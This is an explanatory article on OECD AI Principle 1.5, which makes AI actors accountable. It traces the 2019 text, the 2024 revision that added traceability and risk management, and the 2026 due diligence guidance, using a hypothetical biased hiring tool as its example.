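# OECD AI Principle 1.5: the accountability of AI actors

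## The 2019 principle and what it means by accountability

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation whose 38 member countries use it to compare policies and agree on common standards. On 22 May 2019 its Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence (AI). The Recommendation sets out five principles for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that build, deploy or run AI systems. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on research funding, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international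 co-operation.

Principle 1.5, the last of the five for AI actors, covers accountability. The 2019 version was a single sentence stating that AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems. It does not specify to whom they are accountable, or what happens when several of them contributed to the same failure.

### Legal force and drafting

The AI principles are part of an OECD Council Recommendation, which is not legally binding, unlike a Council Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. In the notes to its legal instruments, the OECD describes Recommendations as a political commitment, with an expectation that Adherents (OECD members and non-members that have signed up) "will do their best to implement them".

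Forty-two countries initially adopted the principles, according to *What are the OECD Principles on AI?*, a page from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, two of whose staff took part in the drafting. The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024) counted 46 as of December 2023: all OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD's overview page gives the number as 47.

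A government that ignores the Recommendation faces no sanction. The only check is a periodic report to the Council on implementation, the first of which was due after five years. The Council also "calls on" AI actors to put the principles into practice, but only governments made the commitment. Principle 1.5 therefore binds a company only when a government, a customer or the company itself turns it into a rule.

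The drafting took about a year. In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group. According to the OECD's published list of participants, the group's chair was Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee. The group had more than 50 members from governments, industry, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. It met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai that February. The committee turned the group's work into a draft and approved it in March. The Council adopted it in May, and in June the G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

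*Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (2019), which records the group's work, presents a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life. The framework matters for accountability because the Recommendation uses those stages to define who counts as an AI actor. The OECD wrote more about accountability itself in *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019), a book that cites the group's proposal. There, accountability means being able to "place the onus on the appropriate organisations or individuals" for a system's proper functioning. The book adds that policymakers need ways to identify the party responsible for a particular decision, to correct the decision before anyone acts on it, and to challenge it afterwards.

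### The sentence, piece by piece

Principle 1.5 begins: "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems". The OECD defines AI actors as those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle, and it expressly includes those who deploy or operate AI. In 2019 it divided the lifecycle into four phases:

- design, data and models, which takes in planning, data collection and model building
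- verification and validation
- deployment
- operation and monitoring

The phases often repeat and need not occur in order, and the decision to retire a system can come at any point while it is running. The current text has a single list of seven steps, from planning to retirement. The OECD considered this version clearer and the same in substance.

A company that buys and deploys a finished system is an AI actor, as is the laboratory that trained it. A person who is only affected by the system belongs to the OECD's wider category of "stakeholders" and is not accountable for it. The OECD's definition of AI actors covers only organisations and individuals, so an AI actor cannot avoid accountability under Principle 1.5 by blaming the algorithm. Some philosophers, by contrast, have argued that software can itself be accountable, in the sense that people can sanction it by modifying or deleting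 it.

The duty covers both whether a system works properly and whether the actor respects Principles 1.1 to 1.4. The OECD did not define "proper functioning". The closest standard is in Principle 1.4, under which systems should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing an unreasonable safety risk. The OECD observed in its book that, in practice, accountability often depended on how a system scored on accuracy or efficiency. Measures of fairness, safety and robustness were becoming more common, but organisations used them less.

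AI actors are also accountable "for the respect of the above principles", meaning all four that come before, so an actor whose system is accurate but opaque, or safe but discriminatory, has still fallen short. Principle 1.1, on inclusive growth and well-being, fits slightly less well because it addresses stakeholders in general, while Principle 1.5 makes only AI actors accountable for it. The OECD's list of criteria for accountability in the book includes human values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, but not inclusive growth.

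The sentence ends with three qualifiers. AI actors are accountable "based on their roles, the context, and consistent with the state of art". The most familiar qualifier is role, which means that developers and operators each answer for their own work.

In the principle, context mostly means what is at stake. The OECD expected more of public bodies than of private firms, especially in security and law enforcement, and noted that transport, finance and healthcare often already have formal accountability mechanisms. It said a person should be involved in decisions in areas such as job screening, credit and criminal sentencing. A machine could recommend a restaurant without human involvement, because the benefits of layers of review would not justify the effort.

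The state of the art limits the duty to what current techniques can deliver. In 2019, some medical models predicted a condition accurately but were too complex for anyone to follow. A hospital using one could hardly be held accountable for explaining each prediction, but it could be held accountable for the error rate, and the OECD accepted that such statistical evidence may sometimes be enough. As methods of explanation improve, the duty grows, and a model's complexity stops being a valid excuse for failing to explain its predictions.

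In 2019, Principle 1.5 was a single sentence that contained no procedures for accountability. Those were in Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. That principle included traceability, which means keeping track of datasets, processes and decisions so that somebody can later analyse a system's outcomes and respond to inquiries. It also included systematic risk management in every phase of the lifecycle, covering privacy, digital security, safety and bias. AI actors were still accountable for both, because Principle 1.5 made them accountable for respecting "the above principles", which included 1.4. The May 2024 revision moved both duties into Principle 1.5.

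### Why "accountability"

The OECD's web page *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* explains why the principle uses the word "accountability". Accountability, responsibility and liability overlap, and their meanings vary between languages and cultures. Liability, in the OECD's usage, generally refers to the adverse legal consequences of what somebody did or failed to do. Responsibility can be moral or legal, and can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Accountability implies an expectation, which may come only from a code of conduct, that guides what an actor does and allows the actor to explain the reasons for it. After a bad outcome, it also implies acting to make the next outcome better.

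The OECD judged "accountability" the best term for its view that actors should ensure that their systems work throughout the lifecycle and should be able to demonstrate it, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing an audit where there is good reason. "Liability" would in any case have been an odd word for a text without legal force. In its book, the OECD treated liability as a separate question and left policymakers to choose among strict liability (where a producer pays for a defect even without negligence), fault-based liability and insurance.

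Suppose a software company trains a tool that scores job applicants and sells it to a retailer, which rejects everyone below a cut-off. A year later, it emerges that the tool scores women lower than equally qualified men.

Asking who is responsible means asking what caused the outcome. The software company trained the tool on past hiring records in which most of the successful applicants were men. The retailer set the cut-off high and never compared the results for men and women. Both companies' actions contributed to the outcome. Liability depends on the country and the contract. A court might make the retailer pay as the employer without considering the software company's role, or the retailer might recover the money from the software company.

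Both firms are accountable in the OECD's sense, and were before the first rejection. The company should be able to show what data it used, what tests it ran and what it told the buyer. The retailer should be able to show why it trusted the tool for these jobs and how it monitored the results. One suitable check, which the OECD describes for loan approvals, is to hold other factors constant and look for a gap between men and women. These duties would apply even if the tool had worked perfectly. Because it did not, both firms also have to correct the problem.

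The OECD has not kept the three words strictly apart. In its 2024 report to the Council, the OECD defined accountability as the expectation that actors will ensure, "and be held responsible for", the proper functioning of their systems. The definition on the web page is nearly the same but omits the quoted phrase.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2019) defines these terms differently from the OECD, in a set of definitions meant for interpreting its principles. She defines responsibility as something a society assigns to individuals for what they do, and accountability as the capacity to assign it to the correct agency. Accountability in this sense is a property of the whole arrangement of people and records around a system, and it can fail even when each participant behaves well. Bryson calls the loss of clear links between the humans involved "brittleness", and considers transparency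 sufficient when one can assign accountability. The hiring tool fails this test if nobody can work out whether the training data or the cut-off caused the harm, though it might pass the OECD's test if each firm had met its own obligations.

*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) treats accountability as a relation with four elements: someone accounts to someone else, for some state of affairs, according to some standard. Under Principle 1.5, AI actors account for the functioning of AI systems, and the other principles supply the standard, but the principle does not specify who receives the account. Principle 1.3 comes closest to doing so, since it says that people adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge its outcome, but it gives AI actors a duty to inform those people, not to answer to them.

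The omission matters because an organisation can be accountable to one group and not to another. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which political scientists have found to be very accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable at all to the people its decisions affect. The software company could likewise meet every term of its contract with the retailer while owing nothing to the rejected applicants.

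### The problem of many hands

When many parties contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them accountable for it. *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem* calls this the issue of "many hands". The problem is severe in AI. Lechterman points out that an AI system typically involves contributions from countless parties, and that its designers have also given some of their control to the machine. Lechterman considers this spread of agency one of the main sources of an "accountability gap", which occurs when the parties disagree about who owes an account to whom, or agree but still cannot give one.

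The objection to Principle 1.5 is that its qualifiers make it easier to avoid accountability. The software company can argue that its role ended at delivery, that the retailer chose the context, and that no test in general use at the time would have caught the fault. The retailer can reply that it was only a customer and never saw the training data. Each argument might be made honestly. Arsenyan and Roloff, who study the question from a management perspective, write that it remains disputed who should detect and remedy the problems AI applications cause. They think existing proposals overlook both the difficulty of designing a complex algorithm with no adverse outcomes and the conflict of interest between the owners and users of some applications. A vendor that wants to sell the same tool to a hundred employers has little reason to look for the one workplace where it fails.

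How serious the objection is depends partly on a philosophical dispute that Lechterman describes. On one prominent view, people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for. The many-hands objection then succeeds, because nobody can be held accountable when every contribution was too small or too remote to deserve blame. Helen Nissenbaum argued in a 1996 study of accountability in a computerised society that people can owe an account for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done, whether or not they were at fault. The OECD's usage is closer to Nissenbaum's. It expects actors to ensure the proper functioning of systems they merely operate, so the retailer has to answer for its hiring tool even if the tool was already defective when it arrived.

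The qualifiers are also defensible because one sentence has to cover a university researcher, a cloud company, a ministry and a shop with a chatbot. A uniform duty would be absurd for some of them. It would require the retailer to document training data it had never seen, or the software company to supervise interviews in a shop it had never visited. The whole Recommendation takes account of actors' different roles. Its preamble refers to a policy environment that applies to all stakeholders "according to their role and the context", and the Council's call to AI actors refers to "their respective roles".

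This is a good reason to scale duties to roles, and it shows that the qualifiers are more than loopholes. But the 2019 text does not specify how much responsibility falls to a developer and how much to a deployer, or who must act first when each has a plausible case against the other. *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem* notes that regulation has traditionally settled these questions, and the OECD left them to governments, which under Principle 2.3 should review and adapt their own rules for AI. Where a government has not done so, a rejected applicant could get well-documented accounts from both the retailer and the software company and still not know which of them owes her a remedy.

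## How the May 2024 revision added traceability and risk management

The 2019 text left organisations to work out what an accountable AI actor does from day to day. The OECD worked on that question before it changed the principle. Wyckoff (2022), in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, proposed a risk assessment at each stage of the lifecycle, with five steps: define, assess, mitigate, monitor and assure. In February 2023, the OECD published *Advancing accountability in AI*, which sets out four steps: define, assess, treat and govern.

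### Four steps in every phase

The OECD drew the steps from existing frameworks. These included ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the OECD's own guidance on due diligence. The OECD expects AI actors to:

- define the scope and context of the system and the criteria for judging its risks, including which AI principles matter in a given phase and who is involved
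- assess what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, both to individuals and to society
- treat the risks by stopping, preventing or reducing the harm, in proportion to its likelihood and scope
- govern the process by monitoring and documenting it, consulting others about it and making risk management part of the organisation's culture

AI actors repeat these steps in every phase of the lifecycle and use what they learn in one step to inform the others. In the hiring tool example, while planning the product, the software company would define fairness to applicants as a relevant principle and decide how large a gap between equally qualified men and women it would tolerate. After collecting past hiring records, it would assess them and find that most successful applicants were men. It could treat the risk by rebalancing the data or abandoning the product, and it would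 record what it chose and why.

After training the model, the company would repeat the steps, because a model can pick up a pattern that nobody noticed in the data. The retailer would begin its own round before deployment, for its own jobs and cut-off score. If the retailer later noticed that few women were passing, it would tell the software company, which would have to reassess the model.

The OECD asks for an assessment at the level of society because small risks can add up. A hiring tool that takes a few points off a woman's score might lose her one interview, but if a hundred employers used it, it could keep her out of a whole line of work.

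Governing happens alongside the other steps and includes auditing. The OECD compares several levels of access that a company might give an auditor. The more the company conceals, the less detailed the audit can be.

The steps are general enough to fit most other schemes. A 2026 OECD glossary matches "define", "assess" and "treat" to the NIST terms "map", "measure" and "manage". *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* argues that compatible frameworks would reduce compliance and enforcement costs. But because the method is so general, organisations largely set their own criteria. A software company that tolerated a large gap between men and women could follow all four steps carefully and still sell an unfair tool.

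### Why the OECD moved the two duties

The OECD moved traceability and risk management from Principle 1.4 to Principle 1.5. According to its 24 April 2024 report to the Council, its work on accountability since the principles were adopted had shown that both apply to every values-based principle and every phase of the AI lifecycle.

The old text supports this reasoning. Principle 1.4 listed privacy and bias among the risks to manage, though they have little to do with whether a system is robust or safe. The 2023 report also no longer fit the old arrangement, because its chapters on assessing and treating risks went through the values-based principles in turn, with sections on people and the planet, fairness and transparency as well as safety.

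Some Adherents had also told the OECD that they found it hard to turn high-level principles into practical measures. The OECD observed that demand for tools to document AI decisions was rising in the public and private sectors, and that standards bodies were already working on impact assessments and risk management frameworks.

The OECD also proposed that Principle 1.5 mention responsible business conduct, its term for the standards by which companies avoid and address harm in their own operations and business relationships. It reasoned that as AI spread through the economy, AI actors would increasingly need to co-operate with organisations upstream and downstream of them. It also suggested limiting "bias" to harmful bias and naming risks to labour rights and intellectual property. The OECD Council adopted the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) nine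 days later, on 3 May.

### The old and new texts compared

Principle 1.5 now has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) is the 2019 sentence, with "state of art" corrected to "the state of the art". Paragraph (b) covers traceability, and paragraph (c) covers risk management and responsible business conduct. The table compares these paragraphs with the version in force until May 2024. The OECD had last amended that version in November 2023 to update the definition of an AI system (OECD, 2023).

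| Element | Before May 2024 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | 1.5: accountability for proper functioning and for respecting Principles 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.5(a): the same |
| Purpose of traceability | 1.4(b): "to this end" refers to robust, secure and safe systems | 1.5(b): "to this end" refers to accountability under 1.5(a) |
| Use of the records | Analysis of the system's "outcomes" and responses to inquiry | Analysis of the system's "outputs" and responses to inquiry |
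| Risk management | 1.4(c): systematic, in each phase, "on a continuous basis" | 1.5(c): systematic, in each phase, "on an ongoing basis" |
| Business conduct | No mention | AI actors should "adopt responsible business conduct" |
| Co-operation | No mention | As appropriate, among AI actors, suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, users and other stakeholders |
| Risks listed | Privacy, digital security, safety and bias | Harmful bias; human rights, "including safety, security, and privacy"; labour rights; intellectual property rights |

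Both versions use the words "to this end", but moving the traceability provision from Principle 1.4 to Principle 1.5 changed what they refer to. In Principle 1.4 they followed the requirement that systems be robust, secure and safe, so AI actors were to keep records for safety. They now follow the general duty of accountability, so AI actors should keep records so they can answer for every principle.

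The hiring tool works reliably and injures nobody, so on a strict reading of the old clause, the software company had little reason to keep records that would reveal a gap between men and women. Under the current text, the company's records should allow it to answer for the tool's fairness. A generous reader could have reached the same result before 2024, since the Recommendation has always described its principles as complementary and asked readers to consider them as a whole, but the revision makes that argument unnecessary.

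The change from "outcomes" to "outputs" makes paragraph (b) match the definition of an AI system, which lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The Recommendation doesn't define "outcomes", which could mean anything that follows from using a system. The hiring tool's score for an applicant is an output, while a shop with hardly any women on its staff is an outcome. The new word is fairer to developers, who can log what their system produces but often cannot see what happens afterwards. However, it also covers less, since the harm is often in the outcome. Paragraph (c) partly makes up for this, because AI actors still have to manage the risks their systems create.

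The OECD gave examples of "harmful" bias, such as bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. The word "harmful" is sensible because almost any useful model is biased in a technical sense. For example, an employer filling a delivery job would want a tool to favour applicants with a driving licence. But the examples are in the report to the Council, and the Recommendation does not define harmful bias or say who should decide whether a bias is harmful. A company could therefore admit to a gap in its scores but deny that the gap was a risk it had to manage.

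Responsible business conduct had previously appeared only in the preamble, which cited the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Adding it to Principle 1.5 extends the duty beyond an organisation's own systems. According to the 2026 glossary, due diligence differs from other kinds of risk management mainly because it explicitly covers business relationships. The retailer should therefore look into the company that sold it the hiring tool, and the software company should consider where its data came from and what its customers do with its product. The term "responsible business conduct" suits companies better than ministries or universities, which can also be AI actors.

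The new wording on co-operation partly addresses the problem of many hands. The OECD's examples of possible partners include hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. Some of these play no active part in the lifecycle and so are not AI actors, but AI actors should work with them where appropriate. The retailer now has some responsibility for the training data and should at least raise the matter with its supplier, but the Council did not specify what happens if the supplier refuses to help.

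The longer list of risks overlaps with Principle 1.2, under which AI actors should already respect human rights and internationally recognised labour rights. Paragraph (c) adds a duty to look for threats to those rights in each phase, before anyone has violated them. Intellectual property is a new addition to the list, and Principle 1.5 is the only one of the ten principles that mentions it. The OECD explained that concern about infringement had grown dramatically with generative AI. A developer should now consider the rights of authors and artists when it collects training data, though the principle does not settle which uses of their work are lawful.

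### What stayed the same

All three paragraphs still use the verb "should". In *Evolving with innovation* (2024), a blog post about the revision, the OECD defended this approach, arguing that governments can adapt non-binding principles to national conditions at a manageable pace. Several Adherents had told the OECD that the principles might not be enough to deal with AI risks without further measures such as regulation.

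The qualifiers also remain, but they differ between paragraphs. The general duty still depends on roles, context and the state of the art. Traceability depends on context and the state of the art, with no mention of roles. Risk management depends on roles, context and the actor's "ability to act". This last phrase, which the Council carried over from the old Principle 1.4, protects the retailer from having to retrain a model it does not control. It gives less protection to the software company, which can retrain the model.

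Principle 1.5 still does not specify an auditor, remedy or penalty. Only the commentary on the OECD's web page mentions audits, and the Council did not adopt that commentary as part of the text. Records should allow "responses to inquiry", but the principle does not specify who may inquire or whether they are entitled to a reply.

Principle 1.3, which the Council also revised, still contains the closest thing to a right of challenge. Previously, AI actors were to enable people to challenge an outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The Council split this into two provisions. AI actors should give plain information about how a system reached its output "where feasible and useful", and they should give people who are adversely affected enough information to challenge the output. The second provision omits that condition, but it no longer requires the information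 to be plain. Better records might therefore help a woman whom the retailer rejected, but Principle 1.5 gives her no way to obtain them.

### Definitions and the next review

Two changes to the definitions affect the scope of Principle 1.5. Retirement is now a separate phase of the lifecycle, so risk management applies to it too. A retailer that stops using its hiring tool should consider what happens to the applicants' data and whether it can still answer questions about past rejections. The new definition also covers adapting an existing model to a specific task, so a company that customises another company's model clearly has an active role in the lifecycle.

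The Council also added "managing risks" to the definition of AI knowledge, the skills and resources that people need to understand and take part in the lifecycle. Under paragraph (c), AI actors should co-operate with suppliers of AI knowledge, who therefore include providers of expertise in risk. The change also matters for governments, because Principles 2.2 and 2.5 encourage them to promote the sharing of AI knowledge.

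The next report to the Council on the Recommendation is due within five years of the revision, by May 2029. After that, the OECD must report at least every ten years, whereas the old text required reports "regularly" after the first. Ten years is a long interval for a technology that changes this quickly, but the Council can update the Recommendation without waiting for a scheduled report. It did so in November 2023, when it updated the definition of an AI system before the OECD had finished its first report.

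As of September 2026, the OECD's official text listed no revision after May 2024. The OECD paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares common descriptions of AI agents with the main elements of the OECD's existing definition of an AI system. Agents are systems that can carry out a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. The paper's stated aims are to clarify the concepts and inform future research and policymaking, and do not include revising the Recommendation. The current wording is broad enough to cover agents, since the definition allows for different levels of autonomy and counts decisions that influence "physical or virtual environments" as outputs. A company that deploys an agent is therefore accountable for it under Principle 1.5 and should keep records that allow others to analyse what the agent did.

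## The 2026 guidance on what companies should do

After the Council revised the Recommendation in May 2024, it told the OECD's Digital Policy Committee to develop practical guidance on implementing it. For companies, this led to the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which the Digital Policy Committee and the Investment Committee approved on 26 January 2026. The OECD released the guidance the following month at the India AI Impact Summit. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives the release date as 19 February.

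The OECD wrote the guidance to help companies follow both the Recommendation and the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, its general standards for responsible business conduct. The guidance therefore gives practical detail on responsible business conduct, which paragraph (c) of Principle 1.5 mentions without explaining. The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for complying with the law. According to the OECD blog post *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the European Union back it.

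### Three groups of companies

The OECD addresses the guidance to three overlapping groups:

- suppliers of AI inputs, such as data, labelling, code, computing power, hardware and capital
- companies active in the AI system lifecycle, which design, build, adapt, test, deploy or operate systems
- users, which rely on AI in their own operations, products or services

Companies active in the AI system lifecycle are what the Recommendation calls AI actors. Principle 1.5 gives duties only to them, but the 2026 due diligence guidance also covers suppliers and users. For example, a fund that finances the maker of the hiring tool should now assess the risks its investment poses to other people.

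The retailer's position is less clear. In the guidance, deploying a system means making it available for use, so a retailer that only runs a tool it has bought is a user, though it is still an AI actor under the Recommendation. Whether the retailer counts as a deployer or a user matters little in practice, because the OECD expects due diligence from every group.

Companies that use AI can weigh its risks against the other risks in their business. For example, a retailer could reasonably spend more effort on safety in the factories that make its clothes than on software that predicts demand for umbrellas. Small companies should also carry out due diligence, but in proportion to their size. The OECD encourages them to share the cost through industry initiatives.

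### The six steps

The guidance applies the OECD's general due diligence framework to AI. A company should:

1. embed responsible business conduct in its policies and management systems
2. identify and assess actual and potential harms
3. cease, prevent and mitigate those harms
4. track what it has done and whether it worked
5. communicate how it has dealt with the harms
6. provide for remedy, or co-operate in it, when appropriate

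Much of this overlaps with the four steps of 2023. Remedy is the main addition.

The maker of the hiring tool would begin by putting a senior manager in charge of due diligence and writing its expectations into contracts with customers. It would keep a register of its AI systems, screen each one with a questionnaire, and assess in depth only those that showed signs of high risk. The hiring tool would need an in-depth assessment, since CV-sorting software is among the high-risk uses that the OECD collected from other frameworks. The company might then release the tool to a few employers and check the results before selling it more widely.

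The fifth step partly settles who should receive an account, which Principle 1.5 leaves open. Companies should publish the significant risks they found, how they ranked them and what they did about them. If a company has caused or contributed to a human rights harm, it should also give the people affected the relevant information, promptly and in an accessible form. The retailer and the software company would therefore owe an account to the rejected applicants as well as to each other. They could still withhold commercial secrets, and the guidance gives the applicants no way to check whether a secret is genuine.

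### Cause, contribution and direct linkage

What a company should do about a harm depends on how the company is involved in it. "Leverage" in the table means a company's ability to influence what a business partner does.

| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company's own activities produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred |
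| Contribution | The company's activities produce the harm in combination with others', or substantially help or encourage someone else to cause it | Stop or prevent its contribution, remedy its part of the harm, and use leverage to reduce the remaining risk |
| Direct linkage | A business relationship connects the harm to the company's operations, products or services | Use leverage to get the business partner to prevent or reduce the harm |

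The OECD illustrates these with invented companies. Company V trains a generative model on public data and its subscribers' private information. Because V doesn't properly inform the subscribers and fails to stop the model from leaking their information in its outputs, it causes the harm to their privacy.

Company X sells a surveillance system that analyses camera footage, emails and internal messages, and flags workers who often speak negatively about their employer. One customer, Company A, has reportedly been fined for union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. Company A uses the system to help dismiss warehouse employees it believes are organising a union. X contributes to the harm because it designed a system whose intended use was likely to cause harm, did not build in sufficient safeguards and sold the system to a customer with A's record.

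X also gives an academic institution access to the system for a productivity study, and the institution uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD concludes that X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the stated purpose was unlikely to cause harm and the customer was not a foreseeable risk.

This conclusion is harder to accept. The system and the gaps in its safeguards are the same, and software that reads employees' messages is easy to misuse no matter who has it. The OECD's reasoning holds up if contribution depends on what a seller could have foreseen, but it gives customers a reason to describe their plans as research. Under the OECD's own definition, X would still seem directly linked to the harm through its product. X should at least press the institution to stop.

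In the last case, Company Y is developing a system to detect a form of skin cancer. It buys its training images from Company B, whose workers label thousands of pictures, some of them graphic. Many of the workers report harm to their mental health, and B offers them no support. Y is directly linked to this harm but does not cause or contribute to it. If Y keeps buying from B and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm over time.

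By the same reasoning, the retailer causes the harm when it rejects women on the basis of unfair scores, and the software company probably contributes to it. This addresses the problem of many hands better than the text of Principle 1.5 does, because each company has something to do and should not shift its responsibility to another. However, a contribution must be "substantial", and the OECD explains only that this excludes minor or trivial ones. The guidance also has no method for dividing the cost of a remedy between two companies.

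The guidance also covers a supplier that refuses to help, a situation the Council left open in 2024. If the software company will not share its test results, the retailer can consult academic studies or independent ratings while it keeps asking. It can make future orders depend on improvement, work with other customers where competition law allows, or suspend the relationship. Ending the relationship is a last resort, and the OECD acknowledges that it may be impossible with developers of general-purpose AI or chip manufacturers because there are so few of them. A customer that cannot leave should record the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier and reconsider if circumstances change.

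### Ranking risks

The developer of a general-purpose model may be linked to harms through thousands of customers. The OECD accepts that such a company cannot deal with everything at once, and recommends starting with the most significant risks. Companies should judge these by four factors:

- scale, or how grave the harm is, as when a court uses AI to determine the length of criminal sentences
- scope, or how far the harm reaches, as when biased recommendations lead a welfare service to cancel aid to thousands of families
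- irremediability, or how hard it is to restore people to their earlier situation, as when a chatbot recommends self-harm
- likelihood, which is high if, say, a fifth of a chatbot's users report that it shares violent content

The first three make up severity. There is no formula for combining severity with likelihood. If one risk is severe but unlikely and another is mild but likely, the company should monitor both and be ready to respond to the one it considers more significant at the time.

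The guidance leaves companies a lot of judgement in ranking harms. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might rank a lost interview as a minor harm. An applicant could reply that the tool affects thousands of people and that nobody can give her the job once someone else has it. To address this, the OECD says companies should consult the people at risk, explain their criteria publicly and set targets with deadlines. These measures would make a self-serving ranking easier to spot, but nobody has the power to overrule it.

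### Records for traceability

The guidance is more detailed than paragraph (b) of Principle 1.5 about what a company could document, "where relevant and feasible":

- how people use the system, and the risks the company has identified
- where the data came from and how the company collected and processed it
- the complete code, including the software libraries it needs
- how to run the code so as to reproduce the outputs, including the settings and computing requirements
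- how people use the outputs, and whether an AI system generated them
- how the company monitors the system, including performance measures, thresholds, expected behaviour and responses to problems
- the system's deficiencies, limitations and biases, and whether and how the company has told the relevant people about them

The OECD does not expect companies to disclose source code or proprietary datasets unless the law requires it. It suggests different documents for different readers, from a short label to a full technical report.

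These records mostly describe the system as a whole, and the list has no entry for individual cases. With the code and settings, the software company could run the hiring tool again, but it could reproduce one woman's score only if somebody had also kept her application. Elsewhere in the guidance, the OECD recommends that companies explain automated decisions that may significantly affect people, including the logic and main parameters. A company could hardly do that for a past decision without a record of it.

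### Remedy and complaints

Under the sixth step, a company that has caused or contributed to a harm should try to put the people affected in the situation they would have been in without it. The rejected applicant might have her application reconsidered or receive compensation for lost earnings. The OECD also lists rehabilitation, such as medical or legal help; acknowledgement or an apology; and measures to prevent a repeat, which can include shutting the system down. A company that is directly linked to the harm but did not cause or contribute to it should use its leverage to get its partner to provide a remedy.

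The OECD considers that its approach fills gaps in other frameworks in two areas, remedy and the involvement of affected people. Its cross-references support the claim about remedy. The OECD matches provisions of the US NIST framework and the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a 2023 code for organisations developing advanced AI, to earlier steps, but lists none from either for remedy.

The guidance also connects AI to an existing complaints system. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints under them. According to an annual OECD report, 52 countries have one. Any person or organisation can complain about a multinational's conduct anywhere in the world, either where the company is based or where it operates. The office offers mediation or conciliation, publishes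 a final statement and can make recommendations. The process depends on consent. Because complaints concern the Guidelines, Principle 1.5 applies only indirectly, as a standard for judging whether a company's due diligence on AI was good enough.

Two complaints from before the guidance dealt with a closely related subject. In December 2021, 16 Rohingya complained to the Irish office about Facebook's role in the 2017 violence in Myanmar. Victim Advocates International (2022), the group that assisted them, argued that Facebook's algorithm had amplified disinformation and hate speech by military officials. The complainants wanted mediation and, among other things, money for schools in a refugee camp in Bangladesh. The Irish office transferred the case to its US counterpart in June 2022. OECD Watch, a civil society network that tracks these complaints, lists no later result.

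The other complaint, brought by the Society for Threatened Peoples, concerned the bank UBS and its alleged relationship with Hikvision, a Chinese company whose surveillance technology, according to the society, was used to monitor Uyghurs. In its initial assessment, the Swiss NCP (2021) accepted the case but took the view that UBS had no business relationship with Hikvision. BankTrack and OECD Watch's *Swiss NCP misses the mark on UBS links to mass surveillance* (2021) objected that UBS appeared as the owner of Hikvision shares it had bought for clients. The proceedings ended without a remedy from UBS. The complainant's account, BankTrack's *Complaint proceedings against UBS discontinued*, attributes this to the bank's unwillingness to take responsibility for "passive investments".

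The guidance would help in a similar case today, because the OECD now counts investors as suppliers of AI inputs and suggests that they question companies, file shareholder resolutions or, as a last resort, sell their shares. But the guidance does not settle whether holding shares for clients creates a business relationship.

The Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2026) has since cited the Recommendation in a case that was not about AI. It rejected a former employee's complaint, mainly because other proceedings were better placed to deal with it. Some of the employee's submissions cited paragraphs of the Guidelines that do not exist. The independent examiner thought that generative AI might have produced some of the material, but made no finding. In an annex that gives only the examiner's own views, the examiner drew on the Recommendation to argue that a person should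 review any AI output used in such cases, and that whoever submits it remains fully responsible for its accuracy. This applies the idea behind Principle 1.5 to the complaints process.

### Criticism and evidence of use

OECD Watch spent two years pressing for a stronger text alongside trade unions and other civil society groups. It welcomes the six steps and the emphasis on consulting affected people. Its main objection is that the OECD did not list, with examples, the harms of AI to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society. The OECD says it chose a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the guidance would stay current as understanding of AI risks develops.

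The OECD's reason is understandable, because a fixed list would go out of date quickly and companies might ignore anything missing from it. The guidance also contains more examples than the criticism suggests, including the list of high-risk uses, the invented companies and the illustrations of severity. But the examples are scattered, and a company without a baseline can more easily overlook a harm that is inconvenient to its business. The OECD could have published a list of known harms and updated it separately.

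OECD Watch also criticises the OECD for not addressing governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI. This is partly fair, because the guidance has much less on what a company should do when the abusive customer is the state itself. It does mention policing and border control as high-risk uses, and it says companies should consider staying out of, or withdrawing from, countries whose laws conflict with human rights.

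Business at OECD and the Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represent employers and unions at the OECD, also gave feedback on the guidance. The final text protects commercial secrets and repeatedly names workers and trade unions among the people companies should consult.

The OECD planned to launch an online tool in mid-2026 that may provide some of the missing detail. It intended the tool to help companies understand AI risks and compare national frameworks with the guidance, and planned to add to it as research became available. OECD Watch said it would push for examples covering the leading risks and types of company.

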